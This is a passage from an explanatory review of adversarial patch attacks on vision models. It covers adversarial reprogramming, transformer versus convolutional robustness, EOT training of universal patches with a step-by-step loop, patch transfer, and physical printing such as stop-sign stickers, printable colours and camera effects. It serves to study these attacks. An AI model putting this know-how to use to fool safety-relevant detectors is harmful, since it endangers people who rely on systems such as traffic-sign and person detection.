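Besides causing errors, a fixed border pattern can make a trained network perform a different task. Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein introduced this technique, called adversarial reprogramming, in 2018. They put a small picture, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a full-sized input, filled the surrounding area with a trained pattern, and assigned ten ImageNet classes to the ten digits. An ImageNet classifier could then sort the digits with high accuracy without any change to its weights.

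Visual prompting uses the same idea for a helpful purpose. Hyojin Bahng and colleagues (2022) trained a 30-pixel-wide border to adapt CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to new classification tasks without changing the model's weights.

In both methods, the border has to leave the answer dependent on what is in the middle, whereas an attacker's frame can succeed by forcing the same wrong answer on every picture. The results therefore show that a border can change how a network uses the rest of the picture as well as override it. However, these borders are much larger than an attacker's frame, so neither result is evidence about frames a few pixels wide. In a 224 × 224 input, the pattern around a 28 × 28 digit covers 98% of the area, and a 30-pixel border covers 46%.

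### Are transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks?

Early comparisons often concluded that transformers were more robust because they use information from the whole picture. *Patch-Fool* (2022) attacked the attention given to a single square and concluded that transformers are not necessarily more robust. The models are difficult to compare because they usually differ in training as well as design. Gu and colleagues found that changing the normalisation method, a technical detail of training, could considerably alter a ResNet's vulnerability. They therefore trained ResNet50 and DeiT-small, which are similar in size and accuracy, with exactly the same settings. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures on which each model failed when attacked.

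| Change to the picture | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 96 of the 196 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption of all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial pattern in 1 square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial pattern in 2 squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial pattern in 4 squares | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer did better on images with natural damage such as blur or noise, and worse on those with deliberate patches. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give a damaged square little weight but can also give an adversarial one too much. Further tests support this explanation. Dividing every match $Z_{ij}$ by a constant greater than 1 spreads the weights more evenly (a constant of 2 would reduce the 90% weight in the earlier example to 18%), and this made the transformers more robust. Mixer, which also cuts the picture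 into squares but has no attention, and Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, were both about as robust as a ResNet.

The patches in the table lined up exactly with the tokens, which makes a transformer easier to attack. With patches at random positions, the success rate of the one-square attack on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the rate for the ResNet.

*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in another controlled comparison of DeiT-small and ResNet-50. Once the convolutional network used the transformer's training recipe, the two were equally robust, including against patches made of textures. The disagreement may arise because texture patches don't target individual tokens, whereas Gu and colleagues' patches did.

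More recent work does not produce a simple ranking either. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches with random noise. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 60.85% with the patch alone to 12.49% with added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny lost much less accuracy. This is consistent with the table, since the added noise is a natural corruption. Alrasheedi and Zhong conclude that transformers are more vulnerable to every attack they tried, but their strongest evidence comes from a transformer with 200 classes, while the convolutional networks had only ten. When the transformer also had ten classes, the frame succeeded on 99% of pictures, compared with 99.7% for ResNet-50. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) applied patch techniques developed for convolutional networks to transformers that decide whether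 a picture contains a person. The patches also worked on the transformers, but each transformer's resistance depended strongly on its pre-training method and the size of its pre-training dataset.

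## How is one patch made to work on any image and at any position?

A patch made for one picture usually fails on another, and LaVAN's single-picture patches failed when moved by one pixel. A printed sticker has to work despite both changes. Brown and colleagues solved this in 2017 by training one patch on many pictures while moving, resizing and rotating it at random.

The method combines two earlier ideas. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one faint pattern, added to the whole picture, can change a network's answer on most natural photographs. Its algorithm goes through training pictures one at a time, adding to the pattern the small change that pushes each picture over the decision boundary. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) contributed the second idea, expectation over transformation (EOT), which aims to make a single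 altered picture or object keep fooling a network as it turns, changes size or changes brightness. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations do not automatically survive such transformations, so an attacker who needs a pattern to work across images and survive transformations has to train for both.

EOT maximises the average log-probability of the target class over a chosen range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs, each with its own faint perturbation and random target class. The transformations included rotation by up to 22.5° either way, scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, the network classified 96.4% of the randomly transformed versions as the target class.

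### The objective and the pasting step

Brown and colleagues apply this average to a patch, and add the choice of picture to the random draws:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Training looks for the patch $p$ that makes $J(p)$ as large as possible. Here $y^{*}$ is the target class, $x$ a training picture, $l$ a position, and $t$ a combination of scale and rotation. The patch-application operator $A$ resizes and rotates the patch, then pastes it into the picture at $l$. In the mask notation used earlier,

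$$A(p,x,l,t) = (1-m_{l,t})\odot x + m_{l,t}\odot p_{l,t},$$

where $p_{l,t}$ is the transformed patch at its new position and $m_{l,t}$ is the matching mask.

The logarithm gives extra weight to draws on which the patch is failing. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 2% improves the objective as much as raising it from 45% to 90%. A patch therefore cannot score well if the target's probability is close to 100% on some pictures but close to zero on the rest.

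A typical training loop has these steps:

1. Start with a patch of random colours.
2. Draw a few training pictures, and for each one draw a position, a scale and a rotation.
3. Paste the transformed patch into each picture.
4. Run the pictures through the network and compute the log-probability of the target class.
5. Trace the gradients back through the pasting, rotation and resizing to the patch's own pixels, and average them over the pictures.
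6. Move the patch's pixel values a small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip them to valid colours.
7. Repeat with new random draws.

Step 5 is possible because each pixel of a resized or rotated patch is a weighted mixture of the original patch's pixels, so resizing and rotation can be differentiated just as the network's layers can. The new draws in step 7 stop the patch from adapting to one fixed set of positions and angles.

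### What each random draw buys

Training the patch on different pictures stops it from depending on one background, and it may not take many. Croce and colleagues used only 200 training pictures for the gradient-based universal patches described earlier, and both of their methods succeeded more than 92% of the time on new pictures given to the same network.

Training a patch at random positions removes the need for exact placement. Random scales help when the distance to the camera varies, and random rotations help when the sticker is crooked. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured the effects of scale and rotation separately. They made simulated patches on ResNet-50 for 15 target classes, of which five were easy to target, five were of medium difficulty and five were hard. The table gives average success across all test conditions, including those outside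 the training range.

| Training range | Easy classes | Medium classes | Hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright only | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Rotated up to 45° either way | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| Rotated to any angle | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| One distance (7 units) | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| Distances from 4 to 10 units | 67% | 57% | 20% |

Training a patch over a wider range of conditions usually made it more reliable overall but lowered its peak success rate. For the medium classes, patches trained only upright succeeded nearly 100% of the time when upright but failed as soon as they were rotated. Patches trained at every angle succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at all angles.

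A patch trained with EOT is not guaranteed to work outside the range of transformations used in training. Brown and colleagues advise anyone who prints their sticker to keep it within 20° of vertical. Averaging also cannot restore detail that a transformation destroys. When Lennon and colleagues turned patches sideways to the camera by 70°, the success rate fell to zero in almost every case, even when training had included angles of up to 60°.

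### Why averaging removes exact alignment and costs area

Take one value $i$ in the patch, and let $g_i(d)$ be the slope of the target's score with respect to it in draw $d$. One draw fixes the picture, position, scale and rotation. The slope has two parts:

$$g_i(d) = c_i + v_i(d).$$

The common part $c_i$ is the same in every draw, while the varying part $v_i(d)$ averages to zero. A patch made for one picture and position can exploit both, but a shift of one pixel changes $v_i$, and a pattern that relied on it stops working. The training loop averages slopes over many draws, so the varying parts largely cancel and mainly the common parts shape the patch.

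The common part must come mostly from the network's response to the patch itself, not from the training photographs. Over many positions, each patch pixel lands on most parts of the picture, so the slopes of the original photographs average to roughly the same value for every patch pixel. On their own, they would produce a patch of one colour rather than a detailed pattern. A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so a texture that triggers a filter in one corner can also trigger it in the middle.

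Alignment still matters because networks process pictures on a coarse grid. The final cells of ResNet-50 are 32 input pixels apart, so a patch can line up with them in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways. Random positions cover all these alignments, and averaging over them favours features that work in most of them.

Giving up the varying part makes each pixel less useful. Suppose that $c_i$ and $v_i$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_v$. In the linear approximation, the average gain per pixel value is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}$ for a single-picture patch, but only to $\sigma_c$ for a universal one. For the same total gain, the ratio of their areas is therefore

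$$\frac{a_{\text{universal}}}{a_{\text{single}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_c^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the slopes in two random draws. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the area, and one of 0.04 multiplies it by five. Real networks are not linear, so the formula explains why generality costs area but cannot predict how much.

Athalye and colleagues observed the same trade-off with faint perturbations, which generally had to be stronger to survive a wider range of transformations. A faint perturbation can be strengthened without covering more pixels, but a patch already uses the full colour range, so it has to cover a larger area.

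The problem also arises in attacks on commercial models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for one perturbation that would steer any picture towards a chosen target in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They report that making the perturbation universal suppresses the picture-specific cues that earlier methods relied on.

### What Brown and colleagues tested

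Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four kinds of patch, all with "toaster" as the target:

- a white-box ensemble patch, which they trained on all five networks and tested on the same five
- a white-box single-model patch, which they trained and tested on one network
- a black-box patch, which they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth
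- a photograph of a real toaster, as a control.

For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 randomly chosen test pictures. The toaster photograph did much worse than the optimised patches.

Karmon and colleagues summarise the white-box result as about 90% success when the patch covers about 10% of the picture, or a square about 71 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 picture. A disguised patch needed about 35%. The black-box patch also needed more area than the white-box one. Croce and colleagues note that when it covered about 5% of the picture, its success rate was about as low as that of their own patches when transferred between VGG and ResNet.

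With 400 pictures, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The choice of target class is a more serious limitation, because results for toasters may not hold for other classes. Croce and colleagues made universal patches for ten classes using only the scores each network returned. Patches for "digital clock" succeeded 97.0% of the time on VGG and 92.5% on ResNet, while patches for "colobus", a kind of monkey, succeeded 80.1% of the time on VGG and 0% on ResNet.

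The black-box test may also have been fairly easy, because VGG16 and VGG19 are closely related and Xception derives from the Inception design. If the fifth network was one of these, training had already included a similar one. The test therefore only weakly supports the paper's claim that an attacker need not know what type of classifier is in use.

Brown and colleagues then printed the ensemble patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was still a white-box attack, since VGG16 was one of the training networks. They also tried the patch on Demitasse, a phone app from another company, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the view. This test combined an unknown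 model with a printed patch, so we can't tell which of the two caused the difficulty. Brown and colleagues had not adjusted the colours for printing, which they suggest may be part of the reason.

### How much area does each kind of attack need?

Croce and colleagues give the most direct comparison, because they attacked the same two network designs in each case. "Black-box" here means that the attacker sees the attacked network's scores, not that the network is a new one. Each cell gives the success rate on VGG, then on ResNet.

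| Attack | Patch | Share of picture | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, any wrong answer | 20 × 20 | 0.8% | 98.3%, 82.2% | 87.8%, 79.5% |
| One picture, chosen answer | 40 × 40 | 3.2% | 99.4%, 94.8% | 72.7%, 55.6% |
| Any picture and position, chosen answer | 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 99.6%, 94.9% | 70.8%, 30.4% |

Forcing a chosen answer is harder than causing any wrong answer. In the black-box tests on single pictures, targeted attacks had four times the area and five times as many queries, but still succeeded less often. Making the patch universal seems to add less difficulty when the attacker has gradients, since success was almost the same at 3.2% and 5.0% of the picture. But the researchers fixed these sizes in advance, so they may not be the smallest that would work. In the single-picture attacks, the attacker could also choose the best position.

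Brown and colleagues' patch needed about twice the area of the universal patch in the table and had a somewhat lower success rate. It had to work at different scales and rotations as well as positions, and one version had to fool five networks. Differences in target class and training method may also have contributed. Brown and colleagues cite a much smaller attack, which changed one pixel in a 32 × 32 picture, about 0.1% of its area. It caused some wrong answer on most pictures, but the attacker had to choose the pixel separately for each one.

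### Do ready-made patches work on other models?

If patches transferred well between models, an attacker could download one and use it without any training. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ImageNet-Patch*. They made ten patches of 50 × 50 pixels, each for a different target class, and trained each one jointly on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. The training used 20 pictures, with rotations of up to 22.5° either way and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre. They then pasted the patches onto 5,000 test pictures, with only random shifts and rotations, and ran 127 models on the patched pictures.

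*The Unseen Adversaries* repeated the test in 2026 with the same ten patches on ten classifiers, nine of which appear below.

| Model | Used to make the patches? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% |
| VGG-16 | No | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% |
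| GoogLeNet | No | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | No | 78.1% | 51.6% | 4.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | No | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% |

The patches transfer well only in causing errors in convolutional networks, not across all the models as the paper concludes. They rarely produced the chosen answer on networks not used to make them, and they had very little effect on the two transformers. Even on the networks used to make them, they were much less successful than Croce and colleagues' single-network patches of the same size.

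The lower accuracy also includes mistakes caused simply by covering the object, especially as the patches stay fairly close to the centre. Pintor and colleagues found that optimised patches lowered accuracy more than random ones, so covering the object explains only part of the drop. They also found that a patch can raise the score of its target class without making it the top answer. On GoogLeNet, the target class came first for 9.0% of pictures but was among the ten highest scores for 48.2%.

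Weakening the rest of the picture makes the patch more likely to determine the predicted class. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, adding Gaussian noise to the patched pictures raised targeted success on VGG-16 from 11.7% to 39.4%. Noise alone would rarely produce the attacker's chosen class.

A patch made to work at any position still works better at some positions than at others. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested the ImageNet-Patch pattern for "plate" and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ResNet-50, the patch succeeded 39% of the time at random positions and 46% when a separate program placed it over the main object. For 84% of pictures, at least one position worked. Shrinking the patch to 10 × 10 pixels lowered that figure only to 69%. (The paper describes this size as about 2% of the picture, but it is 0.2%.) A copy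 that small keeps little of the original pattern, and the search covered thousands of positions, so the 69% is probably due more to the search than to the patch's design.

Training on more models does not guarantee transfer either. *CAAP* (2026) tested patches on each of seven palmprint recognition models in turn, after making them on the other six. An ordinary gradient-based patch succeeded between 7.17% and 62.41% of the time, depending on the test model. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch made on one model lowered that model's score from 0.90 to 0.79 on new pictures, but affected the other models hardly more than a random patch did.

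Cools and colleagues report stronger results on transformers, with patches designed for convolutional networks succeeding between 40.04% and 99.97% of the time. This may not contradict the weak results, because their models only classified whether a person was present, and disrupting that decision is easier than forcing one chosen answer out of 1,000. The study also had no random-noise patches for comparison, so some of the success may come from covering part of the person.

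## Why do printed patches survive a camera when faint noise often does not?

Most of the tests in the previous section used patches pasted into image files. A printed patch reaches the model only after a printer, a lens, a sensor and several pieces of software have altered it. These steps blur fine detail and shift colours, which can erase a pattern that relies on exact pixel values. A pattern is more likely to survive if it has strong contrast and coarse shapes, and if the attacker trained it to work from different views. Confining the pattern to a small region means the attacker need not control the background, but it does not protect the pattern from blur.

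### From image file to model input

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can specify. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared the scanned colours with the ones they had specified. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible. Average chroma, or colour strength, fell by 46%. A printer replaces a colour outside its range with one at the edge of the range, so two different vivid colours in the file can look nearly the same on paper. The sheet's gloss and the light in the room then brighten, darken or tint the whole pattern.

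The lens blurs anything out of focus, and each sensor pixel records the average light from a small area of the scene. That area grows with distance. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ appears $fL/d$ pixels long, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, so at twice the distance it covers a quarter as many pixels. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal 2 metres wide for a car roof, with a pattern of 256 × 256 pixels. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide in a drone image where each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so each image pixel averages about 7 × 7 pixels of the pattern.

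The camera's image signal processor then turns the raw sensor readings into a finished picture. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that these processors are proprietary and that users don't know exactly what they do. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), each processor rendered the same change to the raw data differently. The researchers could design a change that worked with one processor but less than 8% of the time with the others. Finally, software often compresses the picture, crops it and shrinks it to the model's input size, which averages neighbouring pixels again.

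Averaging neighbouring pixels can almost erase faint noise while leaving large, solid shapes largely intact. Suppose the noise alternates between +8 and −8 levels from one pixel to the next, like a checkerboard. A 3 × 3 block contains five values of one sign and four of the other, so they add up to 8 or −8. Dividing by nine leaves a change of about 0.9 of a level, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. In a 2 × 2 block, the values cancel completely. If a pattern instead has solid squares, each 10 pixels wide, that alternate between 64 and 192, the contrast is 128 levels. A 3 × 3 block that lies wholly inside one square keeps its full value, and only blocks that cross an edge mix the two.

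These patterns differ in both strength and coarseness. The table separates the two and shows the largest change left after averaging, in levels out of 255.

| Pattern | After 3 × 3 averaging | After 7 × 7 averaging |
|---|---|---|
| ±8, alternating every pixel | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ±64, alternating every pixel | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| ±8, in 10-pixel squares | 8 | 8 |
| ±64, in 10-pixel squares | 64 | 64 |

Coarse shapes protect a pattern from averaging, but errors of a fixed size, such as sensor noise and rounding, could still swamp the faint squares. A stronger pattern is better protected from these errors. A camera does not remove all real adversarial noise, because some of it varies slowly across the picture, unlike a perfect checkerboard.

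### Faint noise on paper

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how much of the faint noise survives a camera. They attacked Inception v3 by adding noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The "fast" method takes a single step that changes every value by the full amount in the direction of its slope. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of one level each and recomputes the slopes every time. The "least-likely-class" method also takes many steps, but towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability.

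For each method and strength, the researchers chose 102 pictures at random, printed the clean and altered versions on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone from roughly straight ahead in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. The researchers did nothing to help the noise survive this process.

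Their measure is the destruction rate. It counts only pictures that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack:

$$d = \frac{\text{number of these that the model classifies correctly again in the photograph}}{\text{number of these}} .$$

The table gives a selection of results. The three middle columns show how often the model was right.

| Method and strength | Altered files | Clean pictures, photographed | Altered pictures, photographed | Destruction rate |
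|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 4 | 33.3% | 72.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 12.7% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The strongest one-step noise kept almost all its effect when photographed. The least-likely-class noise at strength 4 lost almost all of its effect, since the model did nearly as well on photographs of the altered pictures as on those of the clean ones. The 9.7% of attacks that "survived" in that row may therefore be mostly ordinary mistakes on photographs. Each destruction rate comes from only about 45 to 80 pictures, so it could be off by up to 15 percentage points, but the gap between 12.5% and 90.3% is too large to be chance.

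The attacks that worked best on digital images were the least likely to survive being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler combinations of pixel values, which are easier to destroy. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, they selected pictures on which the attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, expecting these to survive better. The destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the fast method at strength 16, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method.

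They also applied single transformations to 1,000 pictures, using noise of strength 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. This fits the calculation above, because brightening a picture shifts neighbouring pixels together and preserves the differences between them, whereas blur removes those differences.

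### Does distance defeat the attack?

Kurakin and colleagues photographed each print from about the same position, but a car approaches a sign from far away. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether attacks on stop signs survive a change of distance. They used the one-step and iterative methods, with changes of up to 51 levels, and L-BFGS, which looks for a small change that still fools the model. They made some attacks on the object detector YOLO and others on a traffic-sign classifier. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. The table gives the destruction rates.

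| Attack | Made on | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Detector | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | Detector | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | Detector | 51% | 93% |
| One-step | Classifier | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative | Classifier | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | Classifier | 90% | 100% |

Most attacks did worse from farther away. The one-step attack made on the classifier did better, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its coarser pattern. This is weak evidence. The percentages appear to be shares of the clean prints that YOLO found at each distance, so the 22% would be two signs out of nine. YOLO also judged all the photographs, so the last three rows test whether the attacks transfer between models as well as whether they survive printing.

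In a road test, Lu and colleagues attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while YOLO checked two frames per second. The altered signs rarely fooled YOLO. In one run, it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames, then recognised the sign in the rest. The researchers argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames.

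The main reply to Lu and colleagues is that they tested attacks made for a single view. They ask whether an attacker could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and EOT trains patterns to do that. In the survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) present EOT as the way to handle changes in distance, angle and weather. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack on the detector was partly wasted on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. Their results show that strong noise made for one view is unreliable on the road, but not that every printed attack will fail.

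### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained an attack on real photographs of stop signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\big] .$$

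The mask $M$ keeps the pattern on the sign, or on chosen parts of it. The first term penalises large changes, and raising $\lambda$ makes the pattern fainter. The last term averages $J$ over photographs $x_i$, and $J$ is small when the model $f$ outputs the target class $y^{*}$. The function $T_i$ aligns the pattern with the sign in each photograph, so it tilts and shrinks as the sign does.

The middle term is the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had introduced for attacks on printed eyeglass frames. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to every colour on a list of printable ones. The product is zero if the colour is on the list. If the only printable colours were black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a light grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

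Eykholt and colleagues also used random crops and changes in brightness, but they argue that artificial transformations alone can miss physical effects. To decide where to put stickers, they first optimised a pattern over the whole sign with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. They then used a mask to limit the pattern to those places and optimised again.

The laboratory tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60° to one side. The drive-by tests used every tenth frame of video filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier read the stop sign as one particular speed limit sign.

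| Change to the stop sign | Classifier trained on | Laboratory | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract shapes | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers that resemble graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers, abstract shapes | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These results answer Lu and colleagues' question for one kind of model. A single pattern can work from near and far, and a majority vote over frames would not have protected these classifiers. But the test was easier for the attacker than a real road in other ways. The attacker had full access to the classifiers, and the one for US signs was small, with three convolutional layers and 17 classes. Some of its errors were narrow. At 5 feet and 45°, it gave the stickered sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability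 of being a stop sign.

Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every photograph by hand, so the classifiers did not have to find the sign. When they cropped the stickered sign less precisely, targeted success fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the other. Lu and colleagues had tested a detector, which has to find the sign itself. Eykholt and colleagues accept that the two tasks differ, and say they later extended their method to fool the YOLO detector.

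A single sticker on a household object also made Inception v3 misclassify it. The model classified a microwave oven as a "phone" from 9 of 10 positions and a coffee mug as a "cash machine" from 10 of 14.

### Is it the small area or the strong contrast?

A sticker differs from faint noise in at least two ways, because it covers less of the picture and changes the part it covers more. Writers often credit its survival to both differences at once. The next table compares attacks with different combinations of coverage and strength, and shows whether the attacker trained for changing views.

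| Attack | Area changed | Strength | Trained for changing views? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, least-likely class | Whole picture | Up to 4 levels | No | 90.3% destroyed |
| Kurakin and colleagues, fast | Whole picture | Up to 16 levels | No | 12.5% destroyed |
| Lu and colleagues, iterative, on the detector | Whole sign | Up to 51 levels | No | 86% destroyed at 1.5 m |
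| LaVAN, single-picture patch | 2% of picture | No limit | No | Failed after a one-pixel shift |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | Whole sign | Subtle | Yes | 100% success |
| Eykholt and colleagues, abstract stickers (US classifier) | Parts of sign | Black and white | Yes | 100% and 84.8% success |

Confining an attack to a small patch is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to survive a camera. The poster survived without being confined to a small patch, whereas LaVAN's single-picture patches failed after a tiny shift, even without a printer or camera. The stickers did no better than the poster on the same classifier, and slightly worse from a moving car.

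Contrast helps when the rest of the method stays the same. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the strength of the fast method from 2 to 16 levels, its destruction rate fell from 61.1% to 12.5%. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the change must also be large enough for the camera to register. Wei and colleagues say this is why faint whole-picture noise is difficult to use in the real world.

Lu and colleagues' signs failed despite their strong contrast, though, while the subtle poster worked at every distance. The most likely reason is that the poster was trained over many views, but the tests also differed in other ways, since one team attacked a detector and the other a small classifier with hand-cropped pictures. Other evidence also suggests that training over varied views helps. In the tests by Lennon and colleagues described earlier, patches trained only upright failed once rotated.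 *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) tested whole-picture noise on a larger set of 1,000 printed images. An attack designed to withstand shifts, rotation and scaling lowered the classifier's accuracy on the photographs more than any of three other attacks.

### Making the pattern coarse

To avoid fine detail that a camera would blur, many attackers add a smoothness penalty called total variation. For each pixel of the patch, let $v$ be the difference between its value and that of the pixel below, and $h$ the difference between its value and that of the pixel to the right. The penalty is then

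$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{\text{all pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2} .$$

This penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The faint checkerboard from the earlier example scores about 23 levels per pixel, and the bold 10-pixel squares score about 25. The penalty is therefore almost the same for both, although only the squares would survive a camera. It encourages coarse patterns but also discourages the strong edges that help them stand out.

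Too heavy a penalty weakens the attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the penalty's weight for patches that hide cars from a detector in aerial images. With no penalty, the patch lowered the detector's confidence by 33% on average. The reduction was 81% at a weight of 1 and 79% at 2.5, but only 47% at 40, when the patch had become almost a single colour. Woo and Lee ran this comparison only on digital images, so the benefit at low weights can't come from printing. It may come from resizing, since their program shrinks each patched image before passing it to the detector.

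In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) made coarse structure part of the patch by grouping its pixels into irregular regions of uniform colour, called superpixels, at every training step. With fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, the attack was weak, presumably because the pattern was too simple. The two best patches, with 3,600 and 4,000 superpixels, reduced a person detector's average precision on digital images from 100% to 16% and 22%. A well-known earlier patch by Simen Thys and colleagues, trained with total variation, reduced it to 25%. Grouping the pixels only after training reduced it to 31%, so the attacker does better to impose the structure during training.

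Bagley and colleagues then showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, which kept position and lighting the same for every patch. The superpixel patches did better than the earlier one at most distances from 2 to 9 metres. All the patches generally weakened with distance, but the results were erratic, with sudden jumps for some figures. The experiment is good evidence about the camera, but it did not test printing. Adding or removing the total variation penalty made almost no difference to superpixel patches on digital images, probably because the superpixels had already removed most of the fine detail.

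### Choosing colours that a printer can produce

The non-printability score is reliable only if its list of colours matches what the printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues note that most studies use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. They used their scanned chart, and compared two decals trained with the same settings except for the available colours. Half the colours in the decal with an unrestricted palette were at least 8 units from any colour the printer could produce, while the median error for the decal with a restricted palette was zero.

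The printable palette weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others. Shrestha and colleagues trained the decals three times with each palette and tested them in simulated drone images. The printable decals did consistently better on three of the six models that label every pixel, but worse on two of the four object detectors and on a model that finds objects from a text description. A small test with printed decals on toy cars found no successes, but its upper confidence bound of 13.3% does not rule out the 12.1% success rate in simulation.

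A measured list of inks corrects for the printer but not for the camera or the lighting. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, corrects for all three. The attackers print a board of known colours, photograph it where they plan to use the patch, and train a small network to predict how each colour will look to the camera. They apply this correction while optimising the patch. Without it, the printed patch looked noticeably different from the digital version and was much less effective. A correction learned under one lamp with one camera may not work with a different lamp or camera.

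### Which changes should an attacker train for?

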